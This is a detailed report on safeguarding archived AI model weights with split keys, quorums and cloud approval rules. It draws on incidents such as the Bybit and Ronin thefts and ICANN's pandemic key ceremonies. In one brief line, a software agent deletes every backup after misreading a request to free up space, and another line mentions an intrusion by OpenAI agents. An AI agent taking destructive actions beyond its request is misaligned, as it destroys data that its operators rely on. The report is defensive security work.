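Any three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme can open the archive if they agree to, and no arrangement of shares prevents that. The quorum makes such an agreement harder to reach, because a dishonest custodian has to recruit two others and risks exposure with each approach. If one colleague in ten would agree and the other nine would report the approach, the chance of recruiting two without being reported is 1 in 100. The chance could be much higher if the three are old friends or have all just learned that they will lose their jobs.

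Someone can defeat a quorum by ordering or threatening custodians, without recruiting them as willing accomplices. If three custodians report to the same manager, that manager can instruct them to take part, and they may see nothing wrong with it. A court can order the company to open the archive, and employees will normally comply. A criminal can threaten custodians, though threatening three at once is harder if they live far apart and few people know who they are. Using custodians outside the company and in another country makes all of these harder, but it also slows the company's own access to the archive.

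### Deceived custodians: Bybit, 2025

Thieves can also get a quorum's help by lying to the custodians about what they are approving. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The money was in a cold wallet, which is normally kept offline, and moving it required signatures from at least three people.

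Each signer for Bybit's wallet had a separate key, and software on the blockchain, the public ledger that records transactions, checked that enough of them had signed. This differs from splitting a single key, but it also meant that no signer could move the money alone. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers compromised a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare and sign its transactions, rather than the signers' keys. They changed the site's code so that it misbehaved only for Bybit's wallet. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

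The signers could in principle have noticed the attack. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the separate hardware device that holds the signing key. Checking would have been difficult, because the device shows such a transaction as a long string of characters that few people can interpret. The warning sign was an unusual type of operation, but Rivas and colleagues note that Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

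Raising the threshold from three signers to five or seven would not have helped, because signers who all relied on the same website would have been deceived just as easily. The theft formulas assume that signers are independent, and these were not, even though they were different people with different keys.

Custodians of a weights archive have an easier task than Bybit's signers because they need to check only which checkpoint the request would open and which machine would receive its data key. An archive of 40 checkpoints has 40 wrapped keys, so each custodian can keep a list of them on the device that holds their share. The device can then show the checkpoint's name and refuse any wrapped key that isn't on the list. It can identify the restoring machine by a fingerprint recorded when the developer set the machine up. A custodian should also phone the person who made the request, on a number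 known beforehand. These checks take perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable for an archive opened twice a year.

The list and the display are software, so one tampered update could deceive every custodian who uses the same program. As with shares kept in one place, no more than two custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme should depend on the same program or supplier. If both are deceived, they still need a third custodian, whose device shows accurate information. For wallets, Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules. An archive's version could reject any opening that isn't on the rehearsal calendar unless someone declares an emergency.

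Bybit's signers gave up the entire wallet with one approval. Deceived custodians who use threshold decryption would give up only one checkpoint.

### Deletion

A quorum controls who can read an archive but doesn't prevent its deletion, because deleting an encrypted file requires no key shares. A backup administrator who can't read any of the checkpoints may still be able to erase them all, as may a hacker with stolen storage credentials or a software agent that misinterprets a request to free up space. An extortionist could copy the encrypted archive, delete the original, and demand payment for the copy without being able to read it.

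An attacker can make the weights unreadable without deleting them. If a developer uses ML-KEM to wrap shares of each data key for five custodians, the wrapped pieces for one checkpoint take up about 8 kilobytes. Erasing every copy of those pieces makes 1.56 terabytes of weights permanently unreadable, and such a small change could easily go unnoticed until the next restore rehearsal. Custodians can prevent this by keeping the wrapped data keys for the whole archive on the same device as their own share. The extra copies don't help a thief, since only a quorum can unwrap them. However, if the developer wants to delete one model on purpose, the custodians must destroy all these copies as well.

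The storage itself must protect the weight files from deletion. A developer can keep copies under administrators who have no access to one another's systems, with at least one copy on disconnected media or in storage that blocks deletion until a set date. The copies, like the key shares, must be independent, because several copies that one account can delete are no safer from that account than a single copy. Checking each copy's hash every month can reveal a missing copy while others remain to replace it.

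### Known leaks and thefts of model weights

The two best-known leaks of model weights began with copies that the developer had handed out. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a public download link on 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized version of an old Mistral model. These are probably the cases behind RAND's count of at least one irreversible leak and arguably two. A quorum on Meta's or Mistral's backups would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients could read the weights without the developer's key.

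Later cases mostly concern things other than weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, writes that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and networks that Google uses to train AI models, and Ding took them with his ordinary credentials and approved tools. Engineers need such documents for daily work, so requiring a quorum to open them would have been impractical. The case still matters for archives because it shows that one insider could copy confidential files for a year.

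DiMolfetta and Croxton (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* on an alleged recording attempt involving OpenAI. Researchers took it as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. A quorum would not prevent recording, which could threaten an archive if custodians read their shares aloud or type them in view of a camera, and smart cards avoid both.

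A quorum over backup keys does not stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The copying needs no access to the weights because it goes through the same service that paying customers use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three U.S. agencies, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of doing this with billions of tokens of answers from American models. A retired model that answers no requests can't be copied in this way.

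Of these cases, only the OpenAI agents' intrusion could have involved an archive. The only things known to have been stolen were stored secrets. It is not publicly known whether these included a key to archived weights, but if they did, a split key would have mattered. A quorum on backups would therefore have stopped neither of the two weight leaks and might have mattered in one of the four later cases.

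That is a poor record for quorums, but it is weak evidence of how often thieves target archives. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because the leakers published the models, and the Ding case because prosecutors brought charges. A competitor or government that copied an archived model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The company might not notice it either. At LastPass, the alert came on October 15, 23 days after the copying had ended, and was triggered by something else the attackers tried to do. If they had left in September, LastPass might not have learned that its backups had been copied.

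The evidence that thieves target backups comes from other industries, in cases such as LastPass and Uber. Both are well known because the thefts succeeded, so they can't show how often thieves try. In the AI cases so far, weights have leaked through people who had permission to use them. A developer that still hands out readable copies of a model should deal with those copies before it splits the key to that model's backup.

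## Is a cloud backup service's approval rule as good as a split key?

A developer who doesn't want to manage key shares can rent backup storage from the big cloud providers in which certain actions wait until other people approve them. This looks similar to a split key, but it is an approval rule. AI developers have published almost nothing about whether they use such rules for archived weights, so this section relies on the providers' own documentation.

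### How AWS's version works

On June 17, 2025, AWS added multi-party approval to its backup service at no extra charge (AWS, 2025). It works with what AWS calls a logically air-gapped vault, which stores second copies of backups. Software, rather than a physical gap, separates the vault from the customer's machines. AWS keeps the contents in its own accounts, and a lock prevents the customer from deleting a backup for a set period of at least seven days.

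According to AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, the customer should prepare as follows:

1. An administrator creates a second "organization", AWS's term for a group of accounts under common management, and uses it only for recovery. It has its own login system, which AWS advises buying from a different vendor than the main one.
2. The administrator invites trusted people to an approval team in that organization.
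3. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with the recovery accounts, and the owner attaches the team to the vault. The first attachment needs no vote.

If the owner's account later becomes unusable, for example because an attacker has taken it over, the customer gets the backups back through the team:

1. Someone in a recovery account requests access to the vault by its identifier, a long string that the customer should also keep offline.
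2. The approvers receive an email, log in to a web portal and vote. Since May 27, AWS (2026) has also required each of them to enter a six-digit code sent to their email address.
3. The vote closes when enough approvers have accepted or rejected the request, or after 24 hours. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* counts silence as a rejection.
4. If the request passes, AWS automatically creates a read-only view of the vault in the recovery account, and engineers restore the backups from there.

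According to AWS's *Create an approval team*, a team must have 3 to 20 approvers and a threshold of at least two. AWS recommends but doesn't require a threshold below the number of approvers, so a customer can still choose 3-of-3, the arrangement that locked the IACR out of its own election. The team becomes active only if every invited approver accepts within 24 hours.

The administrator of the account that owns the vault can ask to detach or replace the team, but the current team has to approve, as it does for changing its members or deleting it. A lone administrator therefore can't quietly remove the rule. But a team with fewer working approvers than its threshold can't vote to admit new ones. Customers can now run test votes to find out before too few approvers remain. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes these votes as a way to check that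 approvers are active and reachable.

### What the vote doesn't cover

The backup service requires a vote for only four operations, according to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026): attaching a team (after the first time), detaching it, granting a recovery account access to the vault, and revoking that access. Restoring a backup from the account that owns the vault is not on the list. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, that account can restore directly and can also share the vault with other accounts through a separate tool, which AWS recommends for routine restore tests.

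AWS's claim that "no single individual can unilaterally access backup data" is true only of the recovery route. AWS designed the approval vote mainly for ransomware attacks, in which the customer needs to regain access to its backups. The vote doesn't protect an AI developer against theft by an administrator of the account that owns the backups, because a single administrator can read every checkpoint without anyone's approval. The developer can set an organization-wide policy that forbids restores and sharing from that account, but whoever manages the policy can lift it.

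A successful vote also opens the whole vault, which stays open until a second vote closes it. If the developer keeps 40 checkpoints in one vault, rehearsing the recovery of one exposes the other 39 to anyone who controls the recovery account. Threshold decryption releases one checkpoint at a time. A developer using the approval rule could get closer to that by spreading checkpoints over several vaults.

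Microsoft and Google offer approval rules that differ more from a quorum:

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Access from a recovery account, and changes to the team | Mostly deletion and weaker retention, plus restores if the customer adds them | Removing the block on deleting a project that holds backups |
| Who approves | At least two of at least three people | One security administrator | One or more people, as the customer chooses |
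| What the requester gets | A read-only view of the vault | A temporary role | A temporary role |

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a system in which the backup administrator must ask a security administrator for a temporary role before performing a protected operation. There is no vote. The protection is strongest when the security administrator's permissions are in a separate tenant (a separate customer directory), so that a stolen password in one gives no power in the other. The page doesn't list restores among the protected operations, but Microsoft's guidance for its cloud in China does, and it advises customers to protect them because they can expose sensitive data.

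Google's Privileged Access Manager can require several approvals, but Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* applies it only to deletion. The example there requires one approver and grants access for up to an hour. Privileged Access Manager could presumably also control a role that allows restores, but the customer would have to design that setup and check that nobody held restore permission permanently.

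### Counted votes and required shares

Under an approval rule, the provider holds both the encrypted backup and a working key. Its software uses the key once it has counted enough approvals, but the key works without them, so anyone who can change, bypass or fool the count can decrypt the backup. With a 3-of-5 split key, an attacker who controls every server but has only two shares can't rule out any possible key, so the protection doesn't depend on software refusing access.

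Someone could get around the approval vote through the provider itself. AWS keeps the keys of its key-management service in certified tamper-resistant hardware, which makes them hard to copy. But the hardware decrypts for any caller that AWS's software accepts, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software, or an insider who can alter it, could bypass the approvers. A court could also order the provider to open the backup. If Google archived its model weights in its own cloud, the provider's insiders would be Google employees.

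In November, AWS (2025) began letting customers encrypt these vaults with a key they manage. Customers can keep the key in a separate account or organization and control who may use it. This adds a second set of permissions for an attacker to overcome, but AWS's software checks those too. AWS's sample policy also lets the role that copies backups into the vault decrypt with the same key, so an attacker who takes over that role can read old backups. The LastPass backup platform had the same weakness because it stored its own copy of the keys.

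An attacker could also take over the approvers' accounts. AWS (2026) introduced the emailed code in February to stop an administrator of the login system from resetting approvers' passwords and voting in their place. AWS extended the code to votes on air-gapped vaults in May, so for the first eleven months of voting on vaults, such an administrator could apparently have cast every vote. The code doesn't help if the administrator also runs the approvers' email and can read the codes, so approvers should use mailboxes that somebody else administers.

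Adding approvers doesn't help against a flaw in the provider's software or a dishonest insider there, just as adding custodians helps little when one break-in yields every share. A developer with a split key can reduce that shared risk by giving custodians different devices and software, but a cloud customer can't make similar changes to the provider's systems.

### Where the approval rule is better

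Under a cloud backup service's approval rule, approvers hold no key shares that they could lose. An approver who forgets a password gets a new one, and the owner's account can still restore the backups even if the entire team disappears. For an archive that nobody checks, this removes the 0.86% chance that custodians lose too many shares of a 3-of-5 key for anyone to read the archive.

Replacing people is also much easier with an approval rule. Once the team approves a membership change, the new approver has 24 hours to accept, and AWS's *Update an approval team* says the existing team keeps working in the meantime. A removed approver keeps nothing that could open the backup, whereas a split key needs a share refresh each time someone leaves.

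The service also keeps records automatically. Each approval session shows who voted and when, and AWS logs every use of a customer-managed key. With a split key, three colluding custodians who have a copy of the files can open them on a laptop and leave no record. However, the approval portal shows past decisions for at most a month, so a developer that opens its archive twice a year should save them elsewhere.

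An approver needs only a browser, a login and an inbox to vote, so recovery can be quick. The customer can also recover without waiting for AWS's support staff to return a hijacked account. But AWS stores approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, and vaults elsewhere depend on that region for votes, so an outage there could delay a recovery on another continent.

Most importantly, these services protect against deletion, which a split key doesn't do. AWS does this with the vault's lock rather than the vote. Microsoft offers a similar lock that no user can undo, and customers can't cancel their subscription while locked backups remain. Google Cloud lets customers lock a minimum retention period that binds administrators.

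If a developer decides a model is too dangerous to keep, the lock prevents it from deleting the backup until the period ends. If the backup is encrypted with a customer-managed key, the developer could destroy the key instead, which would make the backup unreadable without touching the locked files. An attacker who controls the key's account could do the same. AWS recommends using policies to restrict key deletion and setting alarms for any attempt.

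### One compromised administrator account

Suppose an attacker gains full control of the cloud account that holds an archive of 40 checkpoints.

In the first design, the checkpoints are in an AWS vault with a 3-of-5 approval team and AWS's own key. The attacker starts an ordinary restore, which needs no vote, and gets readable weights. He can also share the vault with his own account. The lock stops him from deleting the backups. If he tries to detach the team, the approvers receive an email about a request they didn't expect, which may be the developer's first warning. The developer can then recover all 40 checkpoints through the team, but the attacker has them too.

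In the second design, the developer encrypted each checkpoint before uploading it to ordinary cloud storage, and five custodians elsewhere hold shares of the wrapping key. The attacker downloads the files but can't read them without three shares. He can still delete every file in the account, and if the developer has no other copy, all 40 models are lost even though every custodian still has a working share.

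| What the attacker tries | Approval rule only | Split key only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or download the checkpoints | Gets readable weights | Gets encrypted files | Gets encrypted files |
| Delete the archive | Lock stops him | Succeeds | Lock stops him |
| Reset approvers' passwords and vote for them | Needs their emailed codes, but has no need to vote | No votes to cast | Gets encrypted files at most |
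| Deceive three people | Opens the whole vault to a recovery account | Opens one checkpoint, with threshold decryption | Opens one checkpoint, with threshold decryption |

The first design would have done better if the developer had forbidden restores from the owning account, because the attacker would then have had to win an approval vote or also take over the account that controls the policy. A large company may well separate those accounts properly, but secrecy would still depend on every permission being correct for as long as the archive exists.

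### Using both

The setup in the last column of the table requires little extra work. The backup program encrypts each checkpoint as it would without a cloud service, then sends the encrypted files to the service. The service encrypts them again with its own key, which does no harm. The developer must do its own encryption before the first backup, because AWS's vault accepts only copies of backups made elsewhere, and a readable original would remain outside the vault.

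The owner's ability to restore without a vote then matters much less, because a restore produces only encrypted files. Engineers can test their backups or fetch a recovery copy without waiting for approvers, and they need the custodians only to decrypt. The approval team has to act only when the developer loses its account, the situation AWS designed it for.

The same five people can probably serve as approvers and custodians. Separate teams would add little security, because an attacker in the owner's account gets the encrypted files without a vote, and needing two quorums would slow an emergency restore. If each team has a 68% chance of gathering a quorum within an hour, as in the earlier 3-of-5 example, two separate teams both do so only about 47% of the time. The shares should still be on devices that the approvers' cloud logins can't reach, or one stolen login could give an attacker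 both a vote and a share.

A developer that has already encrypted the archive itself also has less reason to manage the service's key. AWS recommends its own keys for most customers, and that advice is sound here because a customer-managed key would add little secrecy and would give an attacker another way to destroy the archive.

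## How do backup procedures drift back to one-person access?

An archive can keep five custodians and a written 3-of-5 rule for ten years while the number of people actually needed to open it falls to one. No AI developer is known to have reported this drift in its own archive, so the evidence comes from cryptocurrency, payment cards and the internet's address system.

### Costs that people notice and benefits they don't

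The three people in a quorum have to find a common time for every rehearsal and restore, and when a custodian leaves, all the others have to refresh their shares. The engineers and custodians do this work themselves, but nobody sees the thefts the quorum prevents.

Suppose again that a thief has a 5% chance of compromising any one custodian over ten years. If the custodians drop the quorum and let one of them open the archive alone, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to 5%, about forty times as high. But about 95 of 100 such archives would have no theft, and their custodians would avoid ten years of scheduling, so anyone who judges the shortcut by its results will probably conclude that it was harmless.

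Valentin Averin, who assesses payment companies' key management for the security firm Foregenix, writes in *Top Key Management Failures We See in PCI Assessments* that companies usually design the process correctly and understand it well, but then it decays: "A shortcut here, an exception there". He describes one team generating the keys, another loading them and a third running the hardware, with nobody overseeing the whole process. His firm sells such assessments and he gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's impression. There seems to be no public survey of how organizations store key shares.

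Small lapses add up over an archive's life. Over ten years, two rehearsals a year and seven or eight departures give custodians about 27 occasions to leave a shortcut behind. If they do so on one occasion in 20 and nobody ever undoes it, the chance that the archive ends up with at least one shortcut is about 75%. At one in 100, it is still 24%.

### What each shortcut does to the threshold

The real threshold of an archive is the size of the smallest group that could open it today, whatever the written rule. Six shortcuts lower it in a 3-of-5 scheme:

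| Shortcut | How it usually comes about | Smallest group that can open the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds two shares | A departing custodian hands a share to a colleague who already has one | Two people |
| Shares sit in one shared password store | Somebody wants a backup of the shares | One person who can read the whole store, such as its administrator |
| An engineer saves the combined key for the next test | Gathering the custodians took a week last time | One person who can read the saved key and the encrypted files |
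| A restored plaintext copy stays in place | Somebody may need it again, and restoring takes hours | One person who can log in to that machine |
| A second backup tool copies the same weights | A company-wide tool backs up every disk, including the restoring machine's | One person who runs that tool |
| Emergency access never expires | Engineers needed it during an outage | Usually one person |

Giving one custodian two shares makes theft and accidental loss more likely, even though no one can yet open the archive alone. With the earlier figures, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to 0.73%, because a thief who compromises that custodian needs to compromise only one other. If the custodian would lose both shares together, the chance that the archive becomes unreadable rises from 0.86% to 2.8%.

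A saved wrapping key gives access to every checkpoint, rather than the single checkpoint that a saved data key would open. If the key is in a shared password store, people the custodians didn't consider can sometimes read it. At LastPass, for example, one master password opened both an engineer's work vault and his private one.

Custodians are especially tempted to drop the quorum when the group changes. *BlockSci* (2017), a study of blockchain data, found that Bitcoin users who protected money with several keys often moved it to a single-key address and then back again, perhaps to change who had access. During the move, anyone with that one key could have taken all the money. Archive custodians would create the same risk if they recombined the wrapping key on a laptop to split it again for a new colleague. Share refresh avoids this because the key stays split.

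An archive can also drift toward a state where no one can open it. In the journalists' scenario from Kacsmar and colleagues, Alice has left the news organization when Bob, who has lost his share, needs the files. Although the organization nominally still has a 2-of-3 scheme, it can read the files only because Alice left on good terms.

### Ronin: a permission that outlived its purpose

The Ronin bridge moves cryptocurrency between the Ethereum blockchain and Ronin, the blockchain of the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, each withdrawal needed signatures from at least five of nine computers called validators. Each validator had its own complete key, as Bybit's signers did, so the bridge required a quorum but did not use a split key.

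Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021 it had so many users that it asked the Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran another validator, for help processing free transactions. The DAO let Sky Mavis get signatures from its validator. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked that access.

Attackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee with targeted messages, got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators. They got the fifth signature through the leftover permission. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar-pegged token. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the loss at $625 million.

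Before November 2021 a thief had to defeat two organizations, and afterwards only one. One organization already held four keys, the most that the limit suggested earlier allows in one place under a 5-of-9 scheme, so a single exception was enough to exceed it. An archive that needs three of its five shares and keeps two at headquarters also has no margin. If a custodian elsewhere lends a share to a colleague at headquarters for one weekend and never takes it back, a burglar needs to break into only that building. If the five shares were in five places, one such lapse would put only two in the same building.

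Ronin's first notice, *Community Alert* (2022), explained that the network had set its threshold at five of nine validators because some kept falling behind the rest. After the theft, the network raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped these attackers but also meant that two lagging validators could halt withdrawals. Sky Mavis therefore had to add validators as well. It soon had 11 and planned to have 21 within three months.

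### Multichain: separate servers in one account

Multichain ran a similar bridge on multi-party computation, which, like threshold decryption, keeps a key split even while machines use it. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024), the claimant said customers understood that no single person could control the servers.

On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to the team's account, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team then contacted the server operators and learned that somebody had revoked their access. All the servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

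On July 7, somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge, and it remains unclear who. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the team believed Zhaojun's family had reached the cloud account with information from his home computer. His sister then moved the remaining funds to other addresses, told the team, and was also detained.

These facts come from the company's own statement and from a claimant who was unopposed in court, and the judge made no finding on them. It is also unclear whether the servers were ever under separate control. The operators evidently once had access, which suggests drift, but the account may have belonged to Zhaojun from the beginning.

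If this version of events is right, splitting the key didn't protect against whoever controlled the cloud account, because that person could reach every share. It didn't protect the team's access either, because one arrest locked everyone out.

### Vault: shares that stop being shares

HashiCorp's Vault can lose its split key through one settings change. By default, Vault divides its key into five shares, any three of which unlock it, according to KodeKloud's training page *Unsealing with Key Shards*. Customers can switch to automatic unlocking (with a cloud key, for instance), which HashiCorp recommends to most of them.

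After the switch, custodians receive what HashiCorp calls recovery keys. These are also split into pieces with a threshold, and custodians enter them for the rare operations that still need a quorum. But according to an older edition of HashiCorp's documentation, recovery keys can't decrypt Vault's master key and are "purely an authorization mechanism". The cloud key now does the decrypting. Because five people still hold pieces and three must still cooperate, the custodians may not notice that their pieces now only authorize operations.

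Automatic unlocking is sensible for Vault's ordinary work, but it is dangerous for an archive if a developer keeps the archive's wrapping key in the same Vault as the company's everyday passwords. Once a team turns it on to get fewer calls at night, an attacker who can use the cloud key and copy Vault's storage can get the wrapping key without any custodian. The custodians can also no longer rescue the archive if the cloud key disappears, because their recovery keys cannot open Vault.

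Custodians can tell which of the two arrangements they have by disconnecting the cloud service and trying to open a test file. If they can't open it, they hold votes rather than pieces of the key, which is stored elsewhere.

### ICANN's ceremonies in the pandemic

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, relaxed its quorum much more carefully in 2020. It keeps a root key, which computers use to check that address records are genuine, in tamper-resistant devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one site for a key ceremony and use the key to produce three months of signatures. Each site has seven volunteers, called trusted community representatives, who live around the world and hold credentials for the devices. At least three of them must normally attend.

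The trouble in 2020 began before the pandemic, when the safe failed to open on February 11, the day before a ceremony. Davies (2020), who runs the ceremonies, writes in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. In ten years, the organizers had never before needed the spare day they reserve after each ceremony.

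The next ceremony was due in April, when few volunteers could travel. Without new signatures, address checks would have begun to fail worldwide in July. The board minutes published by ICANN (2020) set out four options in order of preference, each with a condition for moving to the next:

- hold the ceremony as planned
- hold it with volunteers based in the United States only
- hold it with staff in Los Angeles and the volunteers taking part remotely
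- stop signing altogether, which the board considered highly unlikely

ICANN chose the Los Angeles option. Four of the seven volunteers sent their credentials to four different ICANN employees, who used them in El Segundo on April 23. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were to be in the room. The volunteers watched by video and could interrupt. ICANN had planned for an outside auditor to supervise and for the public to watch online. The staff signed nine months of material so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

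The device still required the same number of credentials, but employees of one organization now held enough of them to operate it. Myasoedov (2020) had objected in March on a public mailing list that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. ICANN listed the same concern among the risks in its minutes and answered it with the auditor and the public broadcast.

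The exception was meant to cover nine months but took almost three years to disappear completely, even though everyone could see it. ICANN intended to return to normal in 2021, but in August 2022 it announced only a "partial resumption" of face-to-face ceremonies (ICANN, 2022). The next month, *Root Zone DNSSEC Update* (Davies, 2022) listed the absence of outside witnesses and journalists as the last remaining deviation from normal procedure. IANA, the ICANN unit responsible for the ceremonies, still noted reduced attendance in its record of that November's ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 47* (2022), but not in its record for February 2023, *Root KSK Ceremony 48* (2023).

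The organizers also planned to reissue the volunteers' credentials for El Segundo at the February 2023 ceremony, as they had for Culpeper in May 2022. IANA gives no reason. New credentials would presumably make anything the stand-ins had kept useless, but if that was the purpose, the reissue was planned for 34 months after the handover.

### When an exception is justified

A strict quorum can cause the loss it is supposed to prevent, as the IACR found when one missing key made its election impossible to count. Custodians fall ill, borders close and locks jam, so exceptions are sometimes unavoidable, and somebody has to record, limit and end them. ICANN published its exception, limited it to named people and eventually ended it. Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO knew about theirs but seem to have given it no end date. An exception is safest when it ends automatically. For example, a permission can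 expire after a day, and a share refresh right after the opening can make a borrowed share useless.

Exceptions are harder to justify for a retired model than they were for ICANN, which had a deadline in July, because the model's custodians can wait until three of them are available. Restoring from a recovery copy does have a deadline, so its custodians need a list like ICANN's that names stand-ins before an emergency.

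An archive of weights also has less room for error in secrecy than ICANN does. Davies explains that ICANN's design mainly guards against unnoticed access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows is compromised. A developer can replace a compromised wrapping key, but it can't take back weights that a thief has already decrypted.

Sometimes a permanent relaxation is reasonable too. The payment card industry's *PIN Security Requirements* forbid custodians who together could form a key to report directly to the same manager. Organizations too small to comply may let them do so if no custodian manages another and all custodians are trained to refuse to share their key parts with their manager, sign an agreement to refuse, and learn how to report violations. This exception is written down, and an auditor can check its conditions.

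Another option is to lower the threshold on a schedule. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models an owner and an attacker who both gradually lose access to keys. It recommends starting with a high threshold and lowering it in stages, each with a waiting period during which nobody can move the money. If nobody maintains an archive and each share has a 30% chance of being lost, a 3-of-5 archive has a 16% chance of becoming unreadable, compared with 3% for a 2-of-5 archive. Lowering the threshold raises the risk of theft from 0.12% to 2.3%, which is worthwhile, particularly for old weights that few thieves still want.

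Bitcoin's rules enforce the waiting period before the threshold drops. An archive has no equivalent, and custodians who received 2-of-5 shares in advance could use them immediately, so they would have to create those shares after the waiting period. Custodians who can still meet to do that could instead replace the missing shares and stay at 3-of-5. Lowering the threshold is therefore mainly useful to a developer who expects to stop maintaining the archive.

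### Counting who could open the copy alone

The most direct check is to work out the real threshold, meaning the smallest number of people who could together read the weights. An auditor lists every share, saved key and readable copy, along with everyone who can reach each one, including administrators and anyone who can reset a password. The card industry's *PIN Security Requirements* makes this count necessary by prohibiting anyone with access to one share from having access to enough others to form the key. Auditors also compare the list of custodians with the organization chart to find those who share a manager.

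Suppose that an auditor examines a 3-of-5 archive after four years. Custodian 1 holds share 1 and also share 3, taken over from a colleague who left. Custodian 2 holds share 2. Shares 4 and 5 are in a password store, where their custodians put them and where one administrator can read both. A restored checkpoint is still on a test machine that 12 engineers use. Fixing the problems one after another gives:

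| Repairs so far | Smallest group that can open a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| None | One (any of the 12 engineers) |
| Erase the test machine | Two (custodians 1 and 2, or custodian 1 and the administrator) |
| Also give share 3 to a new custodian | Two (the administrator and any one of three custodians) |
| Also move shares 4 and 5 to smart cards | Three |

After the last repair, the custodians need to refresh all the shares, because the old ones may survive in backups of the password store. If an auditor had stopped after finding the test machine, one fewer person than the written rule requires could still have opened the archive. The count has to cover accounts as well as documents. Multichain's design described separate servers, but only the cloud account showed who controlled them.

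### Comparing openings with approvals

Each custodian's device can count how often it has computed a partial result. Custodians can then detect an unapproved opening by comparing these counts with the record of approved openings. If they approved eight openings in four years and exactly three custodians took part each time, the five counters should add up to 24. A total of 27 means that somebody opened a checkpoint without approval or that a failed attempt went unrecorded.

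The counters don't register a thief's use of a saved key, so the developer also needs the storage logs. Suppose technicians check every file's hash once a month and engineers rehearse twice a year on the same checkpoint. The log should show 14 complete reads of that checkpoint a year and 12 of each of the others. If one of the others is an unreleased model, a thirteenth read of it needs an explanation. For a disconnected drive, a numbered tamper-evident bag and a sign-out sheet take the place of the storage log.

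Someone has to review these records. Averin reports that companies often can't tell which custodians attended a ceremony, and that nobody reviews the logs they do have. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days because Sky Mavis had no system that tracked large withdrawals, and it came to light only when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. ICANN posts materials from each ceremony, so outsiders can easily compare them. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022), for example, lists the annotated script, camera footage and the signing device's log.

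### Rehearsing with a dummy file

Restore rehearsals can reveal drift, but they can also cause it, because each one can leave behind a key or a readable copy. Rehearsing with a dummy file removes most of this risk. The backup program encrypts a file of random data as large as a real checkpoint, and the custodians decrypt it using the same procedure they would use for the real one. If an engineer keeps the data key or forgets to erase the decrypted file, neither gives a thief access to the weights.

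Rehearsals with a dummy checkpoint have to follow the same procedure as the real thing. If the custodians skip the phone call because the checkpoint is only a dummy, they are practicing skipping it. Rehearsing with a dummy also can't test whether the backup program sealed the right weights, so engineers should occasionally rehearse with the archive's least valuable real checkpoint and erase the whole machine afterwards.

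A rehearsal can include a request that the custodians should refuse, such as one to send a checkpoint that isn't on the calendar to an unknown machine. If three of the five approve it, a thief could have deceived them in the same way. If only one does, the developer learns who needs more training without losing anything.

ICANN's practice of recording deviations is worth copying. Its ceremonies follow a step-by-step script, staff record any departure from it as an "exception" in front of witnesses, and the participants discuss improvements afterwards. An archive that rehearsed this way for five years would have a list of the steps that people found inconvenient and are likely to skip next. Regular use also reveals mechanical faults. ICANN discovered its broken lock during maintenance, when a locksmith had two days to drill. An archive that nobody had opened for years might not discover such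 a fault until an emergency, such as a fire.

### Searching for copies nobody recorded

Averin's assessors find forgotten keys in old applications and backups, and keys left unencrypted after a company shared them with a supplier. Leftover weights are easier to search for than keys because they are larger. The backup program can record a hash of each weight file before encrypting it, and a technician can then search the company's storage for matches. The search misses quantized or converted copies, whose contents differ, so the technician should also list every file above, say, 100 gigabytes and ask its owner what it is.

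Such a search won't find a saved data key, because the key looks like any other random data. Rehearsing with a dummy file is better protection against saved keys.

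## What do AI developers and official rules say about archived weights?

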